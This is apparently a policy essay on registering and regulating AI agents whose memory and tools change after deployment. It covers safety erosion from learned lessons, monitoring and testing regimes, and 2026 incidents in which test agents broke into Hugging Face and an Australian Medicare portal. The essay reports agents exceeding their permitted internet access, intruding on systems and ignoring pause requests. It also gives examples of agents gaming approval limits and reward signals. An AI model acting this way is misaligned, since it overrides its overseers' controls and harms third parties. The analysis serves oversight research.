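An agent can do much better if it tests its skills before keeping them. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Luna on 83 of the SkillsBench tasks. It passed 45.5% of attempts with no skills, 42.9% with skills it had written without testing, and 56.4% with skills prepared by experts. The pass rate was 60.7% with skills that an agent running on the same model had drafted, tested and revised after working out why they failed. With these skills, it also passed 30.5% of attempts at tasks it had failed both without skills and with the experts' skills. The experts' skills were much better in cybersecurity, and the method works only where a computer can check the result.

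A regulator would therefore learn very little from a register that counted an agent's lessons or scripts. The purchasing agent's 60 scripts might have made it much more capable or slightly worse, depending largely on whether anyone tested them.

### Harmless lessons and harmful requests

Memory can also change which requests an agent carries out. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven models save lessons from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful requests. The models' weights never changed. After the harmless tasks, the share of harmful requests carried out on one web benchmark rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All seven models became less safe on all three benchmarks.

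The likely reason is that the lessons described how to finish a task but not when to refuse one. To check whether longer prompts could explain the change, Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 38% of the harmful requests, compared with 51% in the matching run with lessons. When the agents could also save records of refusing, they became safer again but also started to refuse harmless requests.

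*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger change in one coding agent. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code at first, and 54.4% after three rounds of ordinary software tasks from which it saved general strategies. The paper also found potential security flaws in more than 76% of cases involving agents that write and reuse tools.

Neither study used a current frontier model, so newer models may change less. A purchasing agent will also rarely receive a request for harmful code. Shao and colleagues illustrate a more likely problem, using a customer service agent that learns that refunds bring good ratings and starts offering them to people who haven't asked. The purchasing agent might similarly save a note that orders below $20,000 arrive sooner because no manager has to approve them, then start splitting large orders into small ones. Because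 the note is true, a person reviewing the agent's notes would have little reason to delete it.

### What each register would record

The proposals differ in how much of this their registers could reflect.

| Proposal | What the entry is keyed to | Changes that somebody must report | Who answers for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' agent IDs | One running instance and the system it belongs to | A new model needs a new system ID; no fixed rule for lessons or tools | Left to existing law, though the ID may help to find the user |
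| Estonia's agent code | A private individual | None in published accounts | Left to existing law |
| AI AGENT Act, June draft | The company that provides the agent | None about the agent, unless the FTC or a certifier adds a rule | The provider, to the FTC; no rule on who bears a customer's loss |
| Hadfield's register | The agent, linked to a liable person or to its own assets | Not specified | Whoever the law makes liable |
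| Werbach's standard tier | The agent, with its function, deployer, data access and autonomy | Not specified | The deployer, up to a limit |
| Algorithmic corporation (A-corp) | A company with human owners and a digital key | Changes of ownership | The A-corp, and its owners in exceptional cases |
| Blycha and colleagues' registry | The agent, tied to a responsible person or company | New sub-agents | That person or company |
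| EU database | A high-risk product | Anything that makes the entry out of date | Mainly the provider |

The manufacturer's purchasing agent would not appear in two of these registers. Estonia's draft, as Daily Baltic reports it, would at first admit only individuals, and the EU doesn't class purchasing as high-risk. Suppose the other six existed on 1 March and everyone filed a correct entry. By 1 September the agent has 400 lessons, 60 scripts, and new tools for placing orders and paying invoices.

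The entry under Warner's draft names the provider, so it is still correct. The A-corp's entry is still correct about the owner. If the registry also lists limits on the agent's authority, as Arbel and colleagues suggest it could, the power to pay would appear there. Werbach's entry records how autonomous the agent is, so it became wrong the day the agent could first place orders without a manager. Under Chan and colleagues' rules, the agent's ID doesn't change until the provider replaces the model on 2 September. No proposal clearly requires anyone to report the 400 lessons.

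Entries that contain the least information about the agent stay accurate the longest. A seller who wants to sue needs only the name of the responsible company, which doesn't change when the agent has been learning for six months. A seller deciding whether to accept a $200,000 order might want to know what the agent can do and how it behaves, and that information goes out of date. A regulator could try to keep it current by fingerprinting the agent, requiring a new registration after large changes, setting an expiry date, or monitoring the agent continuously.

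### Fingerprinting the configuration

A file's fingerprint is a hash, like the ones in the delegation tokens, and it changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the file. The provider could file fingerprints of the agent's instructions, tools, scripts and memory, along with the version of the model. An inspector with access to the agent could recompute them and check whether they match. Goyal and Ray (2026) used a similar check in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* Before collecting their main results, they put their study plan in a digitally signed file so that others could confirm they hadn't altered it later.

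A fingerprint shows that something has changed but not whether the change matters. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions and deleting the rule about managers' approval would both produce a new fingerprint. A single fingerprint for the whole agent would change every time the agent saved a lesson, but one that left out the memory would miss everything Zhao and colleagues measured. Separate fingerprints for each part would work better, because an inspector could ignore routine changes to the memory and still notice a new payment tool.

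Even a matching fingerprint can be misleading, because a new model may use the same memory differently. Goyal and Ray kept an agent's memory the same and changed the model that read it, using two small open models and 48 invented histories, with 160 questions about each. When the memory was a summary in a model's own words, one model scored 9.91 points higher with the other's notes than with its own, while the other scored 13.28 points lower. Facts stored in a fixed format survived the swap almost perfectly. Averaged over both swaps, the loss from inherited notes did not pass the five-point threshold the researchers had set in advance, so the experiment is better evidence that model swaps are unpredictable than that they are harmful.

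On 2 September, the purchasing agent's memory would have the same fingerprint as the day before, but the new model might make better or worse use of it. The manufacturer would get no warning because, as Goyal and Ray point out, the database keeps returning results after a bad migration while the agent's performance drops.

Fingerprints are more useful to investigators. If the manufacturer keeps a dated copy of the agent's files with each fingerprint, a court looking into an August payment can see the files as they were in August. If the manufacturer also filed the fingerprints with someone else at the time, the court can confirm that nobody edited the lessons after the dispute began.

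### Registering again after a large change

A regulator could require a new registration whenever the agent changes enough, as the EU does for high-risk systems after a "substantial modification". Some changes are easy to define in advance, such as a new model, a new tool or a higher spending limit, because they happen on a particular day and someone at the provider or deployer usually decides to make them. A new harness should probably count too. With the same expert-prepared skills, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 61.2% of attempts in one harness and 53.1% in another, according to Li and colleagues.

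Changes to memory are harder to handle because they happen a little at a time. Mistral went from solving 9 tasks to solving 23 by saving many rules, and no single rule turned it into a different agent. Zhao and colleagues also found that agents behaved less safely when they retrieved more lessons at once, although each lesson was harmless. Regulators who review only one change at a time will miss these combined effects.

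The law could require a new registration after a fixed number of lessons, such as 500. Deployers would know when to register again, but 500 lessons about freight prices would trigger the rule and one lesson about avoiding managers would not. An agent could also stay under the limit by merging ten short lessons into one long one. A rule based on behaviour would be more sensible, such as requiring a new registration if the share of bad requests the agent refuses falls by five percentage points. But someone would then have to test the agent just to find out whether it needed to be registered again.

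The deployer would also have reason to describe most changes as small. If registering again takes three weeks and the agent can't buy anything in the meantime, the manufacturer may put off a useful security update or decide that its new payment tool is only an improvement to the old ordering tool.

### Expiry dates and the cost of testing

An expiry date avoids arguments about which changes are large. The registration ends after a fixed time unless the agent passes a new test, whether or not it has changed. The difficulty is choosing how often to test.

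Suppose a country has 10,000 registered agents and each one changes its memory 20 times a day for 250 working days a year. Together they make 50 million changes a year. Suppose also that each test takes two hours. These round numbers are illustrative and not estimates of any real register.

| When the agent takes a test | Tests a year | Hours a year | Changes per agent between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
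| After every memory change | 50 million | 100 million | 1 |
| Once every working day | 2.5 million | 5 million | 20 |
| After a new model, tool or permission, if each agent has five a year | 50,000 | 100,000 | About 1,000 |
| Every quarter | 40,000 | 80,000 | About 1,250 |

Testing every change is not feasible at this rate. A single agent would need 40 hours of tests for each day of work, so testing would fall further behind every day unless the examiner tested several copies at once. If a person had to supervise every test, the country would need 50,000 examiners, each working 2,000 hours a year. Quarterly testing would need only 40 examiners, but each agent would make about 1,250 changes to its memory between tests.

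Faster tests would help, though not enough to remove the choice. Testing every change in the same 80,000 hours that quarterly testing takes would leave an examiner about six seconds per test. Software can screen one new lesson in that time, and the memory system that Tablan and colleagues used already filters out malicious lessons automatically before storing them. But the lessons in Zhao and colleagues' experiment would probably have passed such a filter, because they came from harmless tasks and did damage only when the agent later applied them to harmful ones.

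The timing of the tests matters as well as their number. When Zhao and colleagues tested agents after every 20 steps of learning, unsafe behaviour rose sharply near the beginning and then stayed high. In runs of more than 800 steps, it kept getting worse. If agents in real jobs behave the same way, a regulator that can run four tests in the first year should run one or two of them in the first few weeks, because evenly spaced tests would miss the period when the agent changes most.

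An examiner would also have to stop the agent from learning during the test, because the test would otherwise add lessons to its memory. Tablan and colleagues did this in one experiment by letting agents read a memory but not write to it. The result then describes a frozen copy of the agent, while the real one starts changing again when it goes back to work. The examiner would need to run each task more than once, too. When Mistral solved a banking task while learning from corrections, it solved the same task on its next attempt only 65% of the time.

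The tests would need to cover safety as well as skill, because the lessons that help a purchasing agent find cheaper bearings may also make it quicker to act on a fraudulent email.

### Watching what the agent does

Gardhouse and colleagues prefer continuous monitoring to occasional checks. Under continuous monitoring, a regulator or the deployer would watch the agent's actions instead of inspecting its parts. If the purchasing agent sent five orders of $19,500 to the same seller within an hour, software could flag them without anyone knowing which of the 400 lessons had led the agent to place them. Monitoring also wouldn't require a rule for when a changed agent becomes a new one.

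Monitoring works best for things that happen often. Suppose the purchasing agent receives one fraudulent request a month, and its lessons have lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4%, as happened to the coding agent in Shao and colleagues' experiment. The chance that it refuses three frauds in a row is then about 16%. The monitor would probably reveal the problem within three months, but only after the agent had gone along with a real fraud.

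The manufacturer could find out sooner by sending the agent fake requests. Shao and colleagues did something similar in a 100-round simulation, giving an agent ten test questions after every ten rounds. In a real company, someone would have to keep the fake requests out of the agent's memory and make sure it couldn't actually send money to the imaginary fraudster.

Companies will also resist giving a regulator a live record of everything their agents do, because it would include suppliers' prices and staff emails. They could instead send summaries, such as the number of orders just below the approval limit or the share of suspicious requests their agents refused. The regulator would then depend on the companies' own figures, although it could check some of them against records from banks and sellers.

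The four methods are more useful together than separately. Fingerprinting the tools and instructions takes little effort and would reveal a new payment tool that nobody had reported. Changes of model or permission are rare enough to justify a test each time. For memory, the most practical approach is probably monitoring combined with tests on dates that the deployer can't predict. Even with all four methods, a seller wouldn't know what the agent can do on the day it places an order.

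### Copied and shared memory

In the example of 10,000 agents, each agent had its own memory. The system that Tablan and colleagues tested can instead make a lesson available to every agent connected to the same store, including agents that belong to different users or run on different models. If all 10,000 agents shared one store, it would change 200,000 times a day, and a lesson from any agent could affect all the others. A regulator might save money by testing the shared store once, but the result would apply only to agents with the same model, tools and instructions as the one tested.

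Memory can also outlast the agent that created it. *EpiCon* (2026) moved a store of experience to a different model and raised that model's average score across eleven benchmarks by 3.2 points. Moving the store to a different harness added 4.2 points. Agents in a second harness could also add experience that helped the first, although not every benchmark improved. In *MIGRO* (2026), a new model took over an old model's memory and kept adding to it. After a few handovers, an agent may be using lessons from models that its current provider never supplied.

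Tablan and colleagues found the largest effect when they gave each of their two models a frozen copy of the other's memory. Mistral Large succeeded 28.9% of the time with the lessons Claude Sonnet 5 had saved, compared with 17.0% while building its own memory and 6.4% without any. That was slightly better than Claude Sonnet 5 had done without memory, at 24.8%. Claude Sonnet 5 also improved, to 31.4%, with Mistral's lessons.

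A company can therefore give a cheap model some of a better model's abilities by copying a memory file. This widens the gap left by rules that cover only model weights, because a rule based on training compute would treat Mistral the same before and after the copy. An agent register would also miss the change unless the entry recorded where the memory came from. But the gains vary widely. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that coding agents did best with their own memories. With lessons from DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini's average score rose only from 51.5% to 51.8%.

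Because lessons in an agent's memory can pass to a newly registered agent, cancelling the old agent's registration may achieve little. One response would be to register the memory store separately and list the agents that read from it or write to it. If a seller plants a false lesson in the store, the regulator could find every agent that might have used it.

This would bring in another responsible party, the company that runs the store. In the system that Tablan and colleagues describe, the store's software removes old lessons, resolves conflicts between lessons, and combines groups of lessons into new ones that no agent wrote. An agent's memory could therefore change while the agent was switched off. The manufacturer and the agent's provider might not know about the change, so the store's operator might be the only party able to report it. No entry in the comparison above is keyed to a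 memory store or names the store's operator.

Deleting a false lesson may not undo its effects, because the agent may already have combined it with others. Goyal and Ray tried to repair an agent's notes after a model swap. Without the history behind the notes, they failed in all 48 cases to restore 90% of the new model's normal performance. With that history, they succeeded in 34 of 48 cases for one direction of the swap. They were recovering lost facts rather than removing false ones, but the result is a good reason for companies to keep the records from which an agent drew its lessons. Keeping them would conflict with laws that let people have such records deleted, as Senator Mark Warner's office proposes for consumers in the draft AI AGENT Act.

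### When a changed agent needs a new entry

Regulating the agent solves two problems with model-based rules, scope and attribution. A rule about a purchasing agent covers its payment tool and what it has learned, so nobody has to show that a dangerous ability lies in the model's weights. A registry entry tied to the manufacturer gives an injured seller someone to sue, however often the agent has changed. Neither solution depends on a test or on a theory of what makes an agent the same over time.

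Deciding when a changed agent is a new one is harder, partly because the answer should depend on why someone is asking. The manufacturer should remain responsible for a claim about an August payment after the model swap on 2 September, so the agent can keep its old entry for that purpose. The swap matters a lot for a safety certificate, because the examiner tested the old model. Memory may matter most for an order suspending the agent, because the lessons that led to the payment could persist in another agent with a different registration number.

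A single registration number can't serve all of these purposes well. A register could give each agent a permanent number for tracing its owner, a dated certificate for the version an examiner tested, and a separate entry for any memory the agent shares. Legislators would still have to decide how much the agent may change before the certificate lapses. The experiments don't establish a general limit, because saved skills made some agents better and others worse, and swapping the model could help or hurt depending on which model the agent used first.

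Regulators would therefore still have to test agents to find out what they can do, as they do with models, but they would have far more to test. If 300 companies use one provider's product, built on a single model, and each gives it a separate memory, an examiner could face 300 agents with different abilities by the end of the year.

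## Agents that a register would not hold

Some agents would never appear on a register, because a company is still testing them or because somebody runs them privately and sees no reason to file anything. In June and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into other organisations' computer systems. Both incidents show how hard it can be to find out whose agent did something, and whether registration would help.

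### Five days without a name at Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had found an intruder in its systems earlier that week. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole attack to an autonomous AI agent system. The company's security staff didn't know whose system it was. According to SecurityBrief UK, they also didn't know which model the agents used, or whether a company hosted that model or anybody could download it. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement.

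OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's version of the dates. On 19 July a security alert about OpenAI's own systems prompted an investigation, which connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July, about ten days after the agents got in.

Two people gave Reuters a different account, reported in Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. They said OpenAI realised its agents were responsible after reading Hugging Face's post of 16 July. If so, OpenAI may have known for several days before telling anyone. In both accounts, the victim went public before OpenAI knew what its agents had done.

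OpenAI had some of the information it needed much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and on-call staff decided not to stop the test. A month earlier, an internal team had noticed agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with a related problem in early July did not understand how significant the agents' behaviour was.

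After coming forward, OpenAI accepted that the agents were its own. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told reporters he believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that Delangue also wanted OpenAI to release the details for others to study, and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence.

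### Eighty-three days in Australia

The earlier breach took even longer to come to light. OpenAI had asked an agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of the Australian state of Victoria. The agent was supposed to use published figures, but it gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records.

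Services Australia, which runs the portal, did not notice. Most of the dates below come from emails and text messages released to parliament and set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 24 July | Australia's signals intelligence agency comments publicly on the Hugging Face incident | 35 |
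| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the Medicare breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it at the United Nations | 96 |

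Five weeks before the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on the Hugging Face incident in July, another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government system. The government had no way of knowing, and OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident led it to review billions of old test and training runs.

OpenAI then waited almost a month to tell anyone. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. OpenAI eventually emailed an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, saying its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. But its later statement, which *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces at length, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

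OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Kwon apologised again at the inquiry on 6 October, after chief executive Sam Altman had declined to appear, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. It was also considering making companies report such incidents, a requirement that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic said they would welcome.

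Kwon agreed with a suggestion at the inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't sent its email. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. But Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which a group of its agents took over a German wiki, only after Reuters had written about it. Anthropic's agents have also broken into other organisations' websites, although the company told the inquiry that it had looked for cases involving Australian government systems and found none.

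### What registration would have changed

Hugging Face could have called OpenAI on the day it found the intruder if the agents had carried identifiers like those Chan and colleagues propose. But OpenAI hadn't meant these agents to use the internet, so it had little reason to give them identifiers for dealing with outside services. An agent getting around its developer's controls also has no obvious reason to present one. OpenAI might have attached an identifier automatically to everything leaving its network, but only on routes it knew the agents could use.

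Identifiers would also have given an incomplete picture of who did what. Agents working on separate tests shared information and divided up tasks, and sometimes described themselves as a "swarm". Most of the agents in the main attack ran on an unreleased model, but some running on GPT-5.6 Sol joined in. Chan and colleagues' design links an agent to the agents it creates, but many of these agents had simply found one another. They didn't form one coherent agent either, since some got in the way of others' work and ignored requests to pause. OpenAI stopped them by ending the test runs and quarantining the unreleased model's weights, which didn't require deciding how many agents there were.

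In Australia, an identifier might have left OpenAI's name in the portal's records. That would have saved Services Australia time in an investigation, but it had not noticed anything that called for one.

A register would have helped even less, because Hugging Face had no agent number to look up. Most of the proposed registers also apply only once an agent or its provider enters a market, so they would not cover an agent being tested internally. Requiring an entry for every test run would produce billions of entries for one company.

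A register of test programmes would be more practical. A developer could file one entry for each series of tests, naming the model, the safeguards switched off and someone to contact at any hour. An authority that received Hugging Face's report could then have asked every developer testing agents' hacking skills to check its own systems. This might have produced an answer before 21 July, if OpenAI could have found the activity once it knew where to look. In September it was OpenAI that lacked the government's contact details, and a published address for reporting AI incidents might have saved most of the nine days that the news took to reach the prime minister's office.

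A licence would have made a difference only if it covered internal testing. It could have required that the alert of 27 June halt the test until someone independent had reviewed it. It could also have required OpenAI to notify victims within 72 hours of recording a breach. Australia would then have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still eight weeks after the breach. A licence condition requiring OpenAI to keep its agents offline would have repeated a rule the company already had. A law could also impose the reporting deadline on the developer without licensing each agent.

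### What companies disclose about agents on sale

Agents on the market should be easier to identify than agents in a laboratory. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, including Kolt, covers 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025. The researchers chose them from 95 candidates because they could do general tasks with little supervision and had many users or a major company behind them. They recorded 45 facts about each of the 30, using public documents and corrections from the companies.

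| What Staufer and colleagues found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| Publishes a stable label and network addresses that websites can use to verify it | 7 |
| Uses labels and addresses that make it resemble a person with a browser | 6 |
| Signs its requests cryptographically | 1 |
| Has a safety document about the agent itself, and not only its model | 4 |
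| No published results from the company's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |

Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, so a website could confirm that a visitor was ChatGPT Agent. But seven months later, Hugging Face couldn't identify OpenAI's test agents. The Index left out internal agents because it covers only products that the public can use. A register of products would also leave them out.

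Some companies have a commercial reason to keep their agents hard to recognise. The company Browser Use advertises that its agent can get past systems that block bots and browse "like a human". Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, didn't identify itself. Perplexity has argued that an assistant fetching something for a user works like a human assistant, and that the rules websites set for automated crawlers shouldn't apply to it.

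These figures measure what companies publish, which may differ from what they do. An agent with no published safety results may have passed many private tests. Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The researchers also chose well-known products, many of them from large companies with staff to write documentation, so developers of less prominent agents may disclose even less.

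The low figures matter for any plan that relies on sellers and websites to turn away unidentified agents. The browser warnings that Chan and colleagues took as a model are useful because most honest sites don't trigger them. A shop that refused every agent it couldn't verify at the end of 2025 would have turned away most of the leading products, and few shops would choose to lose those customers. The companies that make agents would probably have to adopt identifiers first, either by choice or because a law required it.

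### Drones and company owners

The United States has already tried to register millions of drones, which are easy to obtain and hard to trace. Owners must register any drone that weighs more than 250 grams, and lighter ones if they use them for work. Since March 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also enforced Remote ID, which requires most of these drones to broadcast an identifying number and their position. A bystander can pick up the number with a phone, but only the FAA and the police can connect it to a name.

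The FAA's register held roughly 800,000 drones in 2024. The rate of compliance can't be calculated from that figure, because nobody has a complete count of the drones people own. Also, commercial operators register each drone separately, but hobbyists register themselves once and put the same number on all their drones, much as one Estonian code could cover several agents.

Even when a drone complies with the rule, police can use its signal only if they know how to read it. In June 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that local police forces had limited knowledge of Remote ID. The FAA was building a tool to give them faster access to the register, but had no timetable for releasing it. Services Australia would have faced a similar difficulty with agent identifiers, since its staff took a day and a half to notice an email.

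Manufacturers also build Remote ID into most new drones, so an ordinary buyer complies by default. Agent identifiers would lack this advantage. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in the Index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, but an agent's scaffolding sends its requests to websites, and a company other than the model's developer often runs that scaffolding. In those cases, the developer can require its customers to identify their agents but can't attach the identifier itself.

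The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, set up a register of company owners by requiring most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them. The Treasury expected about 32.6 million existing companies to file, and most had until 1 January 2025. A few weeks before the deadline, at most about a third had filed, despite the threat of daily fines. Some would no doubt have filed at the last minute, but a court suspended the requirement in December 2024. In March 2025, after several more rulings, the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States. The exemption removed more than 99% of the companies that the rule had covered and left only foreign companies registered to do business in the country.

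Supporters of agent registers often model them on company registration, which is an awkward precedent. Registering a company has been routine for more than a century, but the government gave up recording who is behind most companies within 15 months of starting to do so. An agent's register entry can therefore be accurate and still lead to a company whose owners no federal register lists. The algorithmic corporation would avoid this problem only if its owners had to name the people behind any company that held a share in it.

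Banks still collected some ownership information after the exemption, because a separate rule required them to ask new business customers who owned them. A company could ignore the Treasury's register and carry on trading, but it might not get an account if it refused to answer its bank's questions. This supports the view, which Hadfield shares with Arbel and colleagues, that a register works best when other businesses have to check it.

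### Agents on private computers

People can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, without an account at the company that trained it. If they add scaffolding and tools, they have an agent with no outside provider to issue its identifier or report when it changes. The draft AI AGENT Act would require some of these people to register, but those who didn't would be hard to detect. Withdrawing a licence would also not remove the model from their computers.

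OpenAI expects open-source models to "soon" match the abilities its agents displayed at Hugging Face. In July, Hugging Face couldn't tell whether its intruder was using an open-source model. If it had been, there might have been no company to come forward on 21 July, and investigators would have had to trace the attack from the evidence left behind.

Suppose a ticket reseller in Leeds runs an agent on a home computer to buy concert tickets and resell them at a profit. The agent needs a way to pay, so a bank knows the reseller's name. It also needs an account with the ticket site, which can limit how many tickets each customer buys. Neither the bank nor the site has to know that an agent is involved. If the reseller cheats a customer, the bank's records can identify the person to sue, which is as much as the simpler agent registers are meant to do.

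These checks work because the agent needs something from a business that already keeps records about people. They work less well if the reseller uses a stolen card, since the bank's records then lead to the card's owner. They hardly work for an agent that writes fake reviews, sends threatening emails or breaks into a computer, because it may never need to pay anyone. Arbel and colleagues' proposal to make businesses check agents' credentials has the same limit, since an agent can break into a computer without doing business with its owner.

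A platform must recognise agents before it can treat them differently. This already seems difficult with commercial agents, since the six products in the Index resemble a person using a browser, and the owner of a private agent can copy their methods. The ticket site could ask every visitor to prove that they are human or name the agent acting for them. That would catch more agents, but it would also burden millions of human customers and collect more information about them.

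Hosting companies, which rent out computers, may have more influence over the most capable private agents. Large open-weight models need more computing power than most homes have, so many people who want to run one must rent it. A host usually knows who is paying and can shut down a server after a complaint. But it normally doesn't inspect what its customers run, and businesses that keep confidential files on rented servers would object if it did. A customer who dislikes a host's rules can also move the agent's files to a host in another country, or run a smaller model at home.

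A ban on running these models privately would be hard to enforce and would deprive defenders of a tool they need. When Hugging Face tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, the safety filters on commercial models blocked the work because the records contained attack commands. The company's staff finished the analysis with an open-weight model on their own computers.

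## The case for regulating developers, models or deployers instead

Agent registers would have done little to help Hugging Face in July 2026, because the agents that broke in were still being tested. But the company testing them was well known, and a law could have imposed duties on it long before the break-in. The main alternatives to regulating agents are to regulate large developers, models, or the people and companies that use AI.

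### Large developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on the most advanced AI should cover the large companies that develop it rather than particular models or uses. They have in mind five to ten American firms, and dangers such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems that deceive their own developers.

Part of their case is that model thresholds measure the wrong thing. A threshold for training compute makes sense only if training compute largely determines what a model can do. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which gives better answers when it uses more computing power on a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at maths and coding, though its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Dozens of small models working in parallel might be as dangerous as one large model. And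 if models learn continuously after release, lawmakers will have to decide whether the computing power used to run them counts as training compute.

Some dangers don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a training method, or a company might quietly abolish the body that checks its safety work. In another example, a developer has a very capable agent that lacks secret knowledge about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. Together they could pose a risk that neither poses alone, and a rule based on assessing each model separately would miss it.

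Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with finance. Drug regulators approve products one by one, which works because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so American law regulates many financial firms as companies. An agent that changes with almost every task is more like a financial product than a pill.

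Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that rules about uses would be lighter. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have made companies write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected access to services and opportunities such as jobs, loans and insurance. By their reading, a company that advertised a job on social media might have needed both, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad. A manufacturer that had to file an assessment for each of its agents could make the same complaint.

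### Whether a company's duty reaches memory and tools

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger for regulating a company is spending more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planning to in the current one. Legislators could instead count only spending on computing power, or combine a spending test with a model threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a hybrid in which training one very large model brings all of a company's risky activities under the law. They call this a sensible intermediate step, and California's SB 53, enacted two months after their paper, comes close to it.

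A covered company might have to report regularly whether it had found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any model or system it was training, storing or deploying, and how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to add substantial capability or risk of severe harm, including "integrating an existing model into a new system", so nobody would have to decide whether a changed model counted as a new one.

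This would close much of the weight-scope gap when the developer also supplies the agent. If the developer sold the purchasing agent as its own product, it might well have to disclose a decision to give a million such agents control of their owners' bank accounts. The 400 lessons accumulated without any major decision, but the developer's next regular report would have to mention any dangerous ability it had found in agents with memories like these. The developer can only report abilities it has looked for, so the law would also need to require a minimum of testing.

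In the running example, though, a separate software firm supplies the agent. If that firm spends $40 million a year on AI, neither it nor the manufacturer has any duties under a $1 billion trigger. The scaffolding has to send the relevant lessons to the model with each request, so a developer that hosts the model could search those requests for signs of danger, if its contracts with customers allow it. But if the software firm runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer sees none of these requests.

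Ball and Ramakrishnan expect frontier companies, or firms acting under them, to build and control most of the widely used systems. They concede that their approach would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller firms, and that they have no very good answer to that problem. Lowering the threshold would cover more providers, but it would burden start-ups and stretch regulators, which the high threshold is meant to prevent. A legislature could add a second trigger for companies that supply agents, perhaps based on the value of the payments those agents make.

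Supporters of agent-level rules can reply that even a perfect law on developers wouldn't help a seller with an unpaid bill, because a developer's report to the government won't show whose agent placed the order. They are right about ordinary commercial losses, which Ball and Ramakrishnan weren't trying to address. The reply is much weaker against Ball and Ramakrishnan's main concern, because a duty to report dangerous behaviour in internal tests would have applied to OpenAI whether or not its agents carried identifiers. Ramakrishnan evidently sees room for both kinds of rule, having joined O'Keefe and colleagues in proposing legal duties for agents themselves.

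### Models

Regulators still have reason to examine models, despite the problems with compute thresholds. Nearly all the agents in the *2025 AI Agent Index* rely on one of three families of models, so a regulator who examines those families has examined the core of most leading agents.

Testing models instead of agents saves a regulator a great deal of work. Suppose ten developers each release four models a year, and the regulator spends 1,000 hours testing each model. That takes 40,000 hours a year, while giving 10,000 registered agents a two-hour test every quarter would take 80,000. Each model would also get 500 times as much testing time as an agent gets in one test.

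Testing before release matters most for dangers that begin in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a tendency to deceive would already be in the model when customers received it, and that users could do little to detect it. A purchasing manager can check an order for bearings but can't tell whether the model behaves differently when nobody seems to be checking. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, advocates of model rules also argue that putting the burden on developers leaves everyone else free to use AI as they see fit, which helps the technology spread.

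A developer can also correct many agents at once. If testers discover that a model obeys instructions hidden in invoices, the developer can retrain it, and every agent that uses the hosted version gets the correction. People who downloaded the weights would have to install the new version themselves. A bad correction is more dangerous when it reaches so many agents, and some agents may become worse at using their old notes after the change, so the developer should first test the correction on a sample of working agents.

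Rules for models still need a trigger that determines which models they cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan know of no technical measure that works better than training compute. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

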